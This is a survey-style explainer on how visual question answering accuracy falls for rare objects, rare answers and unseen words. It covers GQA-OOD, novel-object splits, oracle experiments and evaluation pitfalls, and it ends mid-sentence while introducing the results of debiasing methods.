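# Visual question answering about rarely seen objects: how accuracy falls, why, and how to measure it

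## What visual question answering is and what it means for a question to be rare

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question in ordinary language about an image. For example, a system might receive a photograph with the question "What animal is pulling the cart?" Answers are usually a word or two long. One intended use is to help blind people find out what is in front of them. Researchers also treat VQA as a broad test of image understanding, because a question can be about anything in the picture, including the objects, their colours and number, what people are doing, and what a viewer could infer from the scene.

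Visual question answering systems tend to do worse when the object, the answer or the kind of question was rare in their training data. The few categories that make up most of a dataset are called its head, and the many that each appear rarely are called its long tail. In an ordinary photo collection, horses belong to the head and reindeer to the tail.

### The task and its score

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, set the task in its open-ended form, with free-form questions and free-form answers. Online workers wrote three questions for each image, and ten other workers answered each question. People often disagree about such answers ("white", "tan" and "off-white" may all be right for the same sofa), so the score of an answer depends on how many of the ten gave it:

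accuracy = min(number of annotators who gave that answer ÷ 3, 1)

Suppose six annotators wrote "horse", two "pony", one "donkey" and one "mule". The answer "horse" scores 1, "pony" two thirds, "donkey" one third and "cow" 0. The official calculation leaves out each annotator in turn and averages the ten results. An answer given by one annotator then scores 0.3, because that annotator is missing from one of the ten rounds. An answer given by two scores 0.6, by three 0.9, and by four or more 1. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022), in *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, therefore write the rule as min(1, 0.3 × count). A system's accuracy on a dataset is its average score over all questions.

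The rule compares strings of letters, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. The survey *Visual question answering* (2025) gives an example in which "dog" can fail under exact matching because the reference answer is "dogs". The rule can also be too generous. An older review, *Visual Question Answering* (2016), pointed out that if five annotators answer "yes" and five "no", either answer earns full marks. When Agrawal and colleagues scored people in the same way in 2015, they reached only 83.30%. String matching probably lowers scores more than average for rare objects, since some annotators will know the exact name and others will write a general one.

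*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) introduced VQA v2, a frequently used dataset of about 1.1 million image-question pairs. The pairs draw on some 200,000 everyday photographs from the COCO collection, and each pair has ten human answers. Most questions come with two similar images that have different answers, so a system that ignores the image must get at least one wrong.

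The GQA dataset (Hudson and Manning, 2019) has 22 million questions about 113,000 photographs. A program generated the questions from scene graphs, which list the objects in a picture, their attributes and their relations. The balanced version keeps 1.7 million questions and makes the distribution of answers to each kind of question more even, though the common answers remain the most common.

GQA supplies one reference answer per question, so each answer is marked right or wrong. This makes scoring easy but somewhat unreliable. In a manual check of 600 GQA questions, *'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'* (2021) found ambiguous questions, labels that do not match the image, and good alternative answers that the dataset counts as errors.

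### Three generations of model

The first neural systems were classifiers. In the 2015 model of Agrawal and colleagues, one network turned the photograph into a list of numbers and another did the same for the question. The model multiplied the two lists element by element, and its last layers chose among the 1,000 most frequent answers in the dataset. Those 1,000 covered 82.67% of all answers given, and the model could not produce the others.

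Later classifiers processed images more selectively but kept the fixed list of answers. Anderson, He and colleagues (2017), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering*, used an object detector to pick out regions of the image and weighted each region according to the question. Their system won the 2017 VQA Challenge with 70.3% on VQA v2. It chose from 3,129 answers, each of which had occurred more than eight times in training. Developers chose such cut-offs by experiment. *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering* (2017) reports the best overall accuracy with a threshold of roughly 8 to 12 occurrences, which leaves about 2,400 to 3,800 answers and excludes all the rarer ones.

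Agrawal and colleagues calculated in 2022 that a perfect classifier limited to the VQA v2 answer list could score at most 92.9% on VQA v2 and 43.6% on VizWiz, a set of questions that visually impaired people asked about their own photographs. The real classifiers they tested scored at least 21.5 points below the maximum possible score in every condition, so the list accounted for only part of their errors.

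Around 2019, a second generation of models replaced training from scratch with pretraining, an initial large-scale stage of learning from images with accompanying text. *Fine-tuning vs From Scratch* (Jensen and Plank, 2022) lists 22 such models, all transformers, the type of network that also underlies today's language models. A typical one is LXMERT (Tan and Bansal, 2019). During pretraining, it filled in hidden words and image regions, judged whether a sentence belonged to an image, and answered questions by choosing from 9,500 candidate answers. After fine-tuning, a short period of further training on the target dataset, it reached 72.5% on VQA v2, compared with 70.4% for the best comparable earlier system.

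LXMERT was pretrained on 9.18 million image-sentence pairs, but these contained only 180,000 different images, all from COCO and Visual Genome, the collections behind VQA v2 and GQA. Pretraining therefore didn't expose the model to objects missing from those collections. Other models of this generation used captioned web images, and some, such as ALBEF, generated answers word by word instead of choosing from a list.

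Vision-language models take images and text as input and produce text. Most of today's models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into numerical features. A connector, usually a small network, converts these features into the format in which a large language model receives words. The language model then takes the converted image and the question and produces the answer. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) credits LLaVA, an open model from 2023, with making this design the standard, which the InternVL and Qwen-VL families then adopted.

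The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how one family of models combines these parts. The encoder starts from SigLIP-2, a network already trained to match images with text. The connector merges each two-by-two block of image features into one unit for the language model. The developers first trained the connector alone on about 67 billion tokens (the word pieces and image units that the model processes). They then trained all three parts together on about a trillion more, including captions, documents and visual questions.

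Some recent models, such as Gemma 4 12B Unified, drop the visual encoder and pass image patches almost directly to the language model (*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, 2026). *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) compared models with and without an encoder in a controlled setting. Those without one scored lower on VQA on average, even when their language models were given as many extra parameters as the encoder would have added.

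A model that writes its answers isn't limited to a fixed list that leaves out rare ones, so it can name a reindeer even if "reindeer" was never an answer in a VQA dataset. But its knowledge comes from several training stages, which makes it much harder to establish what was rare in its training data.

### What can be rare, and where to count it

The most obvious thing to call rare is the object. Researchers count the images that contain it, using human labels or an automatic detector, or count the captions that mention it. Both counts depend on how specific the categories are. COCO labels 80 categories of object, while LVIS, a dataset for testing detectors, has 1,203, many of them with very few instances, as *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025) notes. Words in captions can also be ambiguous. "Samoyed" is both a breed of dog and a name for a people of northwestern Siberia, so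 a plain search for the word overstates the number of dogs. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) uses precise definitions to tell such senses apart.

An answer can be rare for its question even when every word involved is familiar. "Blue" is among the ten most popular answers in the original VQA dataset, yet it is an unusual answer to "What color is this rose?". This kind of rarity depends on the answer's share among training questions of the same kind. These shares are often lopsided. Goyal and colleagues found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions in the original dataset that began with "What sport is". When they asked workers to find a photograph similar to one of a yellow banana, but with a banana of another colour, the workers often could not. GQA labels each question by its subject and the property it asks about, such as apple and colour, which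 makes this rarity easy to count. *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) built the benchmark GQA-OOD on those labels.

Two familiar things can also make a rare pair, such as a zebra in a city. The simplest measure of this is the number of training images or captions that contain both. But a pair with one rare member will be rare for that reason alone, so a better measure compares the count with what chance would produce. In a set of a million images where 1,000 show a zebra and 50,000 show a city street, about 50 would show both if the two were independent. If only 5 do, the pair occurs a tenth as often as chance predicts, and the natural logarithm of one tenth, −2.3, is its pointwise mutual information (PMI). A PMI of zero means that the two things occur together as often as chance predicts.

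Some types of question are also rare. To measure this, researchers count questions by their opening words or by the operation they require, such as counting or comparing. In the photographic part of the original VQA dataset, 13.84% of the questions began with "what is" and 10.28% with "how many", but only 1.20% with "why". These proportions partly reflect the instructions given to the question writers. For Visual Genome, the source of GQA's scene graphs, Krishna, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Connecting Language and Vision Using Crowdsourced Dense Image Annotations*, required at least one question each with what, where, how, when, who and why for every image.

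Finally, there are named entities, such as a particular bridge, person or model of car. Bridges are common, but a particular bridge may have appeared in only a handful of captions. An entity's frequency is the number of times its name appears in captions or other text. For questions without images, *RPDR* (2026) calls a question long-tail if the frequency of its subject is at or below a chosen threshold. The same definition works for questions about images, but the system must first recognise the entity, since the question may say only "this bridge". According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, most real-world entities are rare. The model's developers sampled prominent entities more heavily and included obscure ones in smaller proportions.

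In *From Head to Tail*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2025) measured how often different nouns, objects, pairs of objects and ways of asking appeared in the instruction-tuning data of LLaVA 1.5, the questions, answers and conversations about images used in its last training stage. On average across the four categories, the rarest 97.25% of entries, the tail, accounted for only 13.75% of the data. The tail's share of the data was a round number in each category (25% for object pairs and 10% for the other three), which suggests that the researchers chose where to separate head from tail. The share of entries in the tail is therefore more informative, and it was 98.0% for objects and 99.6% for ways of asking.

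How often an object appears depends on the dataset. A stethoscope may be almost absent from photographs of streets and kitchens but common in pictures from hospitals. Song and colleagues found clear differences between LLaVA 1.5's training data and two benchmarks commonly used to test it. For a classifier trained only on VQA v2, it is reasonable to count how often an object appears in that dataset, but the same object may have appeared thousands of times in the web captions used to train a vision-language model.

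However, some objects are rare on the web too. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* finds that the concepts in standard recognition tests follow a long tail in LAION-400M and LAION-2B, two large public collections of captioned web images, and argues that internet data tends to have similar tails wherever it is gathered. Web pretraining should therefore help most with objects that a small dataset happened to miss, and least with those that people seldom photograph or write about.

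The training data for many current models is not public, so nobody outside the developer can count how often something appears in it. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) used word frequencies in Google Books as a substitute. These frequencies measure how often people write about something, which is only loosely related to how often it appears in a model's training data.

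### Why overall accuracy can hide the difference

Once there is a rule for dividing common questions from rare ones, a model has two scores: head accuracy on the common questions and tail accuracy on the rare ones. The head–tail gap is the first minus the second, in percentage points. Take a test of 1,000 questions, 900 of them common and 100 rare, and two models:

| | Common questions right | Rare questions right | Overall accuracy | Head–tail gap |
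|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 720 of 900 (80%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 76% | 40 points |
| Model B | 738 of 900 (82%) | 22 of 100 (22%) | 76% | 60 points |

Both models answer 760 questions correctly, so a leaderboard would show a tie, although model A is 18 points better on the rare questions. Model B's 2-point lead on the 900 common questions gives it 18 more correct answers, which offsets the 18 it loses on the 100 rare ones. The fewer rare questions a test contains, the less they affect the overall score. If only 10 of 1,000 questions were rare, gaining one point on the other 990 would roughly make up for getting all ten wrong.

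## Objects that never or seldom appeared in the question-answering training set

Standard test sets contain few questions about unfamiliar things. In Visual7W, a multiple-choice dataset drawn from Visual Genome, only 9% of the test questions contain a word missing from the training questions and answers. Early studies of unfamiliar objects therefore moved questions between the training and test sets until every test question contained something new.

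### Test questions with unseen words

In *Zero-Shot Visual Question Answering*, Teney and van den Hengel (2016) re-split the Visual7W dataset to keep some words out of the training set. "Zero-shot" means that a system must handle something it has no training examples of. From the words that occur fewer than 20 times in the whole dataset, they reserved one random selection for validation and another for testing. They then removed from the training set every question with a reserved word in its text or in any of its four answer options. This left 63,128 questions for training, 10,651 for validation and 10,559 for testing, with 6,847 unseen words in the test set. The training and test sets had no images in common.

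An unseen word appeared in the question in 20% of test items, in the correct answer in 22%, and in a wrong option in 87%. In one item, the question is what animal is in the picture, the correct answer is "dog", and the unseen word, "pitbull", is one of the wrong options. A model can often answer such questions without understanding the new word, and it may even score higher by avoiding options it doesn't recognise.

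The test model was a simple network that averaged the word vectors, combined the average with features from an image classifier, and scored each answer option. When it learned its word vectors from the VQA training questions alone, it scored 59.5% on the standard split and 47.3% on the zero-shot split. Guessing would give 25%, and people scored about 96% on both splits. On questions whose correct answer contained an unseen word, the model scored 36.7%.

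The largest improvement came from word vectors pretrained on Wikipedia and news text, which place words of similar meaning close together. They raised the zero-shot score to 54.1% and the standard score to 64.7%. Teney and van den Hengel also had the system fetch pictures of each word from Google Images, which raised the zero-shot score by 0.7 points but lowered the standard score by 0.9. Their best combination of methods reached 56.0% on the zero-shot split, but on questions with an unseen word in the correct answer it scored only 36.7%, compared with 40.3% for pretrained vectors alone. Its overall gain over pretrained vectors alone came from the other questions, perhaps because the model was better at rejecting unfamiliar options.

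A blind baseline, which answers without seeing the image, shows how much of the score came from text. With pretrained vectors, it reached 48.3% on the zero-shot split, 5.8 points below the same model with the image and slightly above the full model without pretrained vectors.

### Test objects that no training question mentioned

Ramakrishnan, Pal and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Visual Question Answering for Novel Objects*, re-split the original VQA dataset, where systems must supply the answer themselves. They grouped the nouns in its questions into 14 clusters by the types of question each noun occurs in, and labelled a random 20% of each cluster as novel. Questions that mentioned a novel noun, or had one in their answers, went into the test set. The new split had 224,704 questions for training, 5,000 for validation and 116,323 for testing. Of the 3,027 objects in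 the test questions, 811 never appeared in the training questions, and 32,452 test questions mentioned only novel objects.

They trained two classifiers on the original split and again on the new one. Model 1 multiplied image and question features, like the 2015 model described earlier. Model 2 passed the image to a recurrent network as if it were the first word of the question. Their accuracy on open-ended questions, in per cent, was:

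| Answer type | Model 1, original split | Model 1, novel objects | Model 2, original split | Model 2, novel objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54.23 | 39.38 | 48.75 | 34.97 |
| Yes or no | 79.82 | 74.02 | 74.20 | 71.06 |
| Number | 33.27 | 27.52 | 31.42 | 28.27 |
| Other | 40.34 | 23.07 | 33.31 | 16.98 |

The drop of up to 28% that the paper highlights is relative. Model 2 lost 13.78 points, which is 28% of 48.75, and model 1 lost 14.85 points, or 27%. The two splits have different test questions, so some of the loss may come from harder questions rather than unfamiliar objects.

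The yes-or-no questions are the most informative because both models could always produce "yes" and "no", so the losses of 5.8 and 3.1 points cannot come from missing answers. For example, a baseline trained without the word "necktie" could not interpret "Is the little dog wearing a necktie?" The much larger losses on "other" questions come from both this problem and answers that the models had never learned.

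Many novel objects were probably visible in the training images, because 73,487 images appeared in both the training and test sets, with different questions. This didn't seem to help Model 1, which scored 39.33% on test questions about shared images and 39.64% on questions about images that were only in the test set.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues then tried to make up for the missing questions with outside data. They pretrained the part of the network that reads the question on 74 million sentences from books, with or without adding the novel words to its vocabulary. In some versions they also paired sentences about an object with ImageNet photographs of it. Adding the novel words raised accuracy by 0.35 to 1.16 points over the same text training without them. Adding photographs made little difference and sometimes lowered accuracy. The best versions, which also used stronger image features,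 reached 41.84% for model 1, recovering about a sixth of the loss, and 39.91% for model 2, recovering just over a third.

### Why some failures were certain

Developers of early systems kept rare answers off the fixed answer list and usually dropped rare words from the question vocabulary too. They replaced each dropped word with the same "unknown" placeholder, so a question about a cucumber could become identical to one about a corkscrew. *Visual Question Answering with Memory-Augmented Networks* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a photograph with the question "What is the dark green vegetable?" The correct answer was "cucumber", but the earlier systems had excluded that word from training, so they could not give it and answered "broccoli" or "lettuce".

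Lengthening the answer list did not by itself improve overall accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that the 1,000 most frequent answers covered 86.5% of the training and validation questions in the original VQA dataset, and 4,000 covered 93.6%. The extra answers had few examples each and made training harder. Without an external memory, their strongest network scored 62.8% on open-ended questions with 1,000 answers and 62.5% with 3,000.

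The same limit affected the novel-object split. Ramakrishnan and colleagues calculated that only 71.79% of their test questions had answers the model could have learned in training, so even a perfect model of this kind could not have scored higher. If about 86.5% of questions were answerable on the original split, the lower maximum alone would have reduced model 1's accuracy from 54.23% to about 45%. On this rough estimate, missing answers account for about 9 of the 15 points it lost.

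Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights mostly to suit common examples. To keep more rare answers without losing accuracy, Ma and colleagues added an external memory, a table of stored vectors that the network can read and change. For each image and question, the network computes a vector, retrieves the most similar entries from the table, and chooses an answer using both the vector and the entries. It writes new vectors either to the entries it has just read or to those it has used least, which is meant to stop common examples from erasing what was stored from rare ones.

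The memory raised open-ended accuracy from 62.8% to 63.2% with a list of 1,000 answers, and from 62.5% to 63.8% with 3,000. The larger gain with the longer list would be expected if the memory helped with rare answers, but Ma and colleagues did not score those answers separately. With 3,000 answers, accuracy improved most on number questions (36.2% to 39.0%), most of which have common answers such as "two", so the memory may simply have made the network better in general.

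### Withholding whole objects, and withholding the rare ones

Later studies separated the object from what the question asks about it. Whitehead, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Separating Skills and Concepts for Novel Visual Question Answering*, distinguished skills, such as counting or naming a colour, from concepts, such as cars. A system that can answer questions about colour and about cars should be able to give the colour of a car, even if no training question combined the two. They tested their model on such new combinations, and on new concepts for which its training included images and questions but no answers.

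Chen and Zhao (2023), in *Divide and Conquer*, applied a stricter rule. They chose ten objects at random from VQA v2 and ten from GQA, and removed every training question that mentioned one of them or used an image containing one. Their system, POEM, describes each object by its similarity to 1,000 learned prototypes, which capture features such as a round shape or a striped pattern, so an unfamiliar honey jar can share features with familiar containers. They built POEM on XNM, an earlier network that answers in explicit steps.

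On VQA v2, XNM scored 62.05% on known objects and 52.81% on novel ones, and POEM scored 63.80% and 54.82%. The gap was about 9 points for both, so the prototypes improved the system almost equally on known and novel objects. On GQA, the gap was only 1.85 points for XNM and 0.89 for POEM. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on the dataset, and also on which ten objects are randomly removed.

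Withheld objects need not be rare: in one of Chen and Zhao's examples, the unseen object is a woman. In a supplementary experiment on rare objects, they removed the GQA training questions about the 30% least frequent objects and tested only on questions about those objects. POEM scored 55.78% and XNM 54.62%. Each score is nearly 5 points below the same system's score on known objects in the ten-object experiment, though the training and test questions differ. Chen and Zhao gave no score on common objects under the rare-object split, so the experiment compares the two methods on rare objects but doesn't measure the accuracy gap between common and rare objects.

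### What "unseen" can no longer mean

These splits control only the question-answering data. This was already a weakness in 2016, when Teney and van den Hengel allowed zebras to appear in training images as long as no training question was about them. Their image classifier had also been trained on ImageNet, which includes labelled animals. In Chen and Zhao's comparison on GQA, VisualBERT, a model pretrained on captioned COCO images, scored 58.80% on the novel objects, better than XNM. However, they objected that its pretraining data contained those objects.

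Removing an object from the VQA training questions leaves it in the web images and captions used to pretrain a vision-language model. Withholding objects can still test a single training stage. *Prompt the Unseen* (2025) withheld some labels while training the projection layer, which connects the vision encoder to the language model. In most configurations, accuracy on the withheld labels was about 80% or more of the accuracy on the others. This is useful evidence about the projection layer, but the vision encoder and the language model may both have already been trained on data containing the withheld objects.

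Outsiders cannot check what closed models were trained on. *RoboGaze* (2026), a study of how well models judge generated videos of robots, reports having "no visibility into training data" for the closed models it tested. Some of its clips could not have been in that data, because the researchers generated them after the models were released.

Using new photographs rules out memorised images, but the photographs may still show familiar objects. *QuizRank* (2025) compared eight pairs of Wikimedia photographs. Each pair showed the same concept in one photograph uploaded before August 2019 and another uploaded after August 2024. A vision-language model answered the same number of questions correctly for both photographs in four pairs, one more for the new photograph in three pairs, and one more for the old photograph in the remaining pair. Eight pairs are too few to exclude a small effect, but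 using a new photograph of a familiar object, such as a bridge, evidently does not make the questions much harder for the model.

### Newly found species and invented objects

Some recent studies test models on objects that are themselves new, or nearly new, to the models. In *TerraIncognita*, Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues (2025) compared 237 photographs of about 100 rare or possibly undescribed insects from Central and South America with 200 photographs of 100 species that were probably in the models' training data. They call a species "novel" if a model's training data almost certainly included few or no labelled images of it, even if the species is already known to science. They also planned to replace about a quarter of the images every three months, since published test images can end up in later training data.

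Twelve models had to name each insect's order, family, genus and species, or answer "Unknown" where they were unsure. Claude 3 Opus, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 2 Vision were the best at holding back on novel insects, each with 87.76%. But they offered a species name for at most 5% of the known insects, so they hardly distinguished the two groups. GPT-4.1 offered a species name for 61% of the known insects but held back correctly on only 55.27% of the novel ones. Even for the known species, the best F1 score, which reflects both missed and mistaken identifications, was only 3.00 out of 100. The supposedly known insects were therefore a poor example of familiar objects at species level.

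Another approach is to invent the objects. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, generated pictures of 30 familiar things, 30 hybrids (such as a cross between a boar and a toaster) and 30 new objects, and gave each a made-up name. They altered every picture in up to 20 steps and asked people and five models whether the name still applied. The models adopted the made-up names most readily for the new objects, but extended them too far. Halfway through the steps that removed parts or distorted the shape, people on average disagreed that the name still fitted, while most models were neutral or agreed. When the two pictures showed completely different objects, Qwen2-VL still agreed in 30% of cases.

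Such objects can be new as wholes but often have familiar materials and parts, because the image generator that made them learned from existing pictures. Tür and colleagues also found faults in 18 of 100 altered pictures they checked by hand.

Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026), in *What Makes a Gavagai?*, tested newer models on 297 species, nearly all animals, that biologists had described since 2025. Each model received one photograph of the new species and three of other species, then had to classify a further photograph as showing the new species or not. Guessing would score 50%. When the other species were distant relatives from the same phylum, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 97.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 92.6%. When they belonged to the same genus, the scores fell to 75.7% and 76.2%.

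Current models can thus often recognise a species from a single example, even when its name was probably not in their training data. Some of the names may have been, however, because models released in 2026 could have trained on descriptions published in 2025. The photographs of the new species came from articles about them, while the others came from the website iNaturalist, so differences in style may have revealed some answers. Ogata and colleagues didn't run the same test on long-familiar species, so the errors within a genus could come either from the species being new or from close relatives looking alike.

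## Rare answers to familiar questions

A question about familiar things can have a rare answer. Shirts and the colors brown and blue are all common in GQA, but in the group of questions that includes "Is the shirt brown or blue?", "brown" is one of the rarer answers. When Kervadec and colleagues gave five models that question with a picture of a brown shirt, two answered "blue".

Their benchmark, GQA-OOD, measures how often models fail on such questions. "OOD" stands for "out-of-distribution", meaning that the test data's statistics differ from those of the training data. Models train on the usual GQA training set. The benchmark takes all its questions from GQA's validation and test sets and sorts them by whether their answers are common or rare, so a single trained model gets a separate score for each group.

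### How GQA-OOD separates common from rare answers

GQA's labels for subject and property sort its questions into "local groups", such as questions about the colour of violets. The validation set has 132,062 questions in 36,832 groups. Kervadec and colleagues kept only the groups with clearly uneven answers, which they identified by normalised entropy:

normalised entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ÷ log d

Here pᵢ is the share of the group's questions that have answer i, and d is the number of possible answers in the group. The result is 1 if all the answers are equally common and close to 0 if one answer covers nearly every question. GQA-OOD keeps the groups that score below 0.9, so a group with two answers stays in only if the less common one accounts for less than about 32% of its questions.

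Within each remaining group, an answer belongs to the tail if its count is at most α times the mean count per answer, with α set to 1.2. The other answers form the head. Suppose that a group has 100 questions about the colour of roses:

| Answer | Count | Share (p) | −p ln p | Part at α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 60 | 0.60 | 0.306 | Head |
| Pink | 20 | 0.20 | 0.322 | Tail |
| White | 10 | 0.10 | 0.230 | Tail |
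| Yellow | 6 | 0.06 | 0.169 | Tail |
| Blue | 4 | 0.04 | 0.129 | Tail |

The entropy is 1.156. Dividing by ln 5 (1.609) gives about 0.72, so the group stays in. The mean count is 20, so the cut-off is 1.2 × 20 = 24. Every answer except "red" has a count below that, which puts 40% of the questions in the tail.

This cut-off makes the entropy filter necessary. If each of the five colours had 20 questions, every count would equal the mean, and the whole group would be classed as rare.

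The default cut-off is lenient enough to put "pink" in the tail, although one rose in five is pink. Lowering α to 0.5 moves the cut-off to 10 and leaves only white, yellow and blue in the tail, which together make up 20% of the questions. At 0.3 the cut-off is 6, and only yellow and blue remain.

The validation part of GQA-OOD contains about a tenth of GQA's groups but 39% of its questions. Of these 51,045 questions, 17,163 are in the tail. The test part is much smaller, with 1,733 head questions and 1,063 tail questions. A tail accuracy near 50% on the test part has a sampling error of about 3 points either way, so small differences between models may be due to chance. The selection also increases the share of open questions, such as those asking for a colour, because questions with two possible answers are easier to balance.

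Kervadec and colleagues checked that tail accuracy responds to a model's language prior, its tendency to give the usual answer to a question whatever the image shows. They trained BUTD, the region-based system of Anderson and colleagues described earlier, on GQA's balanced training set and on equally large portions of the unbalanced one, where common answers dominate more strongly. On the GQA validation set, overall accuracy was 60.7% with balanced training and 59.8% with unbalanced training, a difference of 0.9 points. The difference was 3.5 points for tail accuracy (45.4% and 41.9%) and 6.3 points under the strictest of three cut-offs for rare answers (24.6% and 18.3%).

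### Why the best tail accuracy and the smallest gap belong to different models

The main comparison includes two blind baselines. One always gives the most frequent training answer for a broad group of questions, and the other is an LSTM network that receives only the question. Among the models that use the image, BUTD and BAN weight its regions according to the question. MCAN is a transformer, and MMN combines a similar network with small modules for separate reasoning steps. LXMERT is the pretrained transformer from the second generation of models. The table gives their results on the test questions. The relative gap is the head–tail gap divided by tail accuracy.

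| Model | Overall accuracy (%) | Tail accuracy (%) | Head accuracy (%) | Head–tail gap (points) | Relative gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer (blind) | 21.6 | 17.8 | 24.1 | 6.3 | 35.4 |
| LSTM (blind) | 30.7 | 24.0 | 34.8 | 10.8 | 45.0 |
| BUTD | 46.4 | 42.1 | 49.1 | 7.0 | 16.6 |
| BAN | 50.2 | 47.2 | 51.9 | 4.7 | 9.9 |
| MCAN | 50.8 | 46.5 | 53.4 | 6.9 | 14.8 |
| MMN | 52.7 | 48.0 | 55.5 | 7.5 | 15.6 |
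| LXMERT | 54.6 | 49.8 | 57.7 | 7.9 | 15.9 |

LXMERT has the best tail accuracy, but BAN has the smallest gap between accuracy on common and rare answers. LXMERT is 2.6 points more accurate than BAN on rare answers and 5.8 points more accurate on common ones, so its gap is larger even though it is better on both. BAN's small gap is therefore no reason to prefer it for rare answers.

The gap in points can also mislead. The baseline that always gives the most frequent answer has a gap of 6.3 points, smaller than LXMERT's, because it does badly on both kinds of question. Dividing the gap by tail accuracy corrects for this. The baseline's relative gap is then 35.4%, more than twice LXMERT's 15.9%.

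MMN and LXMERT both score 59.6% on the full GQA test, but on GQA-OOD MMN trails LXMERT by 1.8 points on the tail and 2.2 on the head. MMN must therefore be more accurate than LXMERT on the questions that GQA-OOD leaves out. Its weakness in uneven groups extends to common answers, although Kervadec and colleagues conclude from LXMERT's higher tail accuracy that MMN has more trouble with rare ones.

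A controlled comparison suggests that pretraining helps with both rare (tail) and common (head) answers. Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues (2021), in *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?*, trained a small version of LXMERT with and without pretraining. Pretraining raised tail accuracy from 42.9% to 47.5% and head accuracy from 49.5% to 54.7%, so the gap between them grew slightly, from 6.6 to 7.2 points.

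Improvements can also raise accuracy almost entirely on common answers. *Supervising the Transfer of Reasoning Patterns in VQA* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2021) combined better image features with extra training on the reasoning steps behind each question. The resulting model scored 59.7% on common answers (the head), 2 points above LXMERT, but 49.1% on rare answers (the tail), slightly below LXMERT. It had only 26 million parameters, compared with LXMERT's 212 million.

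### What happens as the answers become rarer

Since α is adjustable, Kervadec and colleagues could measure how accuracy changed from the full set of questions down to those with the rarest answers. For every ordinary model, accuracy began to fall once the tail shrank to about half of the questions. At the strictest setting of α, it was about 30 points below overall accuracy.

Many of the errors were common answers. LXMERT correctly gave the rare answer "bridge" to the question "What is the man on?", but BUTD and MCAN answered "bike", and BAN and MMN answered "bicycle". To measure such errors, Kervadec and colleagues calculated a head/tail confusion rate, the proportion of tail questions to which a model gives a head answer. LXMERT's rate rose from 25% at α = 1.2 to 42% at α = 0.3. The set of head answers stayed the same throughout, so the rise did not come from counting more answers as common.

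The mix of questions changes along the curve. In a group with two answers, the rarer one must account for at most 15% of the questions to stay in the tail at α = 0.3. Open questions with many possible answers can more easily have answers that rare. Some of the fall in accuracy could therefore come from a larger share of open questions, whose answers are harder to guess. Testing a model on the same questions with better information about the picture partly checks this explanation.

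### A model given the true object labels

To separate vision from the rest of the task, Kervadec and colleagues trained a "visual oracle", a small LXMERT-type transformer that takes the question and GQA's scene graph of the picture as input instead of image features. In their study of transfer, they report that such an oracle scored 91.5% on GQA's validation questions, compared with 61.7% for an ordinary baseline that used features from an object detector.

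The oracle's accuracy and head/tail confusion stayed nearly flat as α shrank. It had learned from the same uneven answers as the other models, so uneven training answers alone are not enough to cause a steep drop. Its steady performance also makes it unlikely that the rare questions were harder to understand or required more reasoning.

Kervadec and colleagues argue that ordinary models rely on usual answers mainly because their visual input is poor. Object detectors miss objects, detect the same one twice or confuse similar classes. If the features leave it unclear whether a rose is red or blue, the more common answer, "red", is more likely to be right, and training rewards a model for choosing it. A model given a reliable label doesn't have to guess. This explanation fits both the flat curve and the ordinary models' frequent choice of head answers.

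However, the oracle avoids having to name features as well as see them, because it receives the same scene graphs that GQA's questions and answers come from. When a question asks for the colour of a blue rose, the input already contains the word "blue". The oracle still has to find the right object and attribute, but it does not have to connect an unusual appearance with a name. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a model fails to see a feature or fails to name it.

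It cannot rule out annotation errors either. If an annotator labelled a coat as a glove, the oracle would receive "glove" and score a point for repeating it, while an ordinary model that correctly answered "coat" would be marked wrong. The manual check of GQA mentioned earlier found labels that don't match the image. If such errors are more common among rare answers, they account for part of the drop in ordinary models' accuracy and would leave the oracle's curve flat.

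The oracle also does not show whether detectors are worse at recognising rare things. Even if a detector were equally uncertain about every rose, a model that guessed "red" when in doubt would make more mistakes on the blue ones.

In another experiment, Kervadec and colleagues took an oracle trained on true labels and, without retraining it, replaced those labels in its input with the classes predicted by a detector. The oracle then scored 58.8% on the GQA validation set, slightly below the ordinary baseline. Its training on perfect labels was of limited use with imperfect ones until it was trained further.

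They therefore started from the oracle's weights and retrained the network on ordinary image features. Accuracy rose from 42.9% to 48.5% on the tail and from 49.5% to 55.5% on the head. The gain was smaller on rare answers (5.6 points) than on common ones (6.0), although they describe the gain on rare answers as particularly high. Starting from the oracle improved the model but did not reduce the gap between rare and common answers. When they added pretraining, the benefit shrank to 0.8 points on the tail and 0.5 on the head.

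The later work on reasoning steps gives more specific evidence that finding the right objects matters. Kervadec and colleagues trained a compact network to predict the sequence of operations needed for each answer, such as selecting an object and then checking its colour. Predicting the operations alone left tail accuracy on the validation questions almost unchanged, at 46.5% compared with 46.9% for ordinary training. Supervising everything except which objects in the image each operation referred to gave 47.3%, and adding that supervision raised it to 49.9%. The same addition raised overall GQA accuracy from 63.7% to 66.2%, so better links between words and objects again helped with more than rare answers.

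### Why methods meant to reduce bias lowered tail accuracy

If models rely too much on usual answers, one possible remedy is to discourage them from learning which answers are usual. Kervadec and colleagues tested three such methods on BUTD. RUBi adds a second branch during training that receives only the question. This branch is meant to learn whatever the question alone can predict, so that the main network learns from the image. RUBi removes the branch before testing. BP replaces the learned branch with answer statistics from the training set. LM is a version of BP in which the main network adjusts how much weight to give the statistics for each question.

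None of the three improved tail accuracy:

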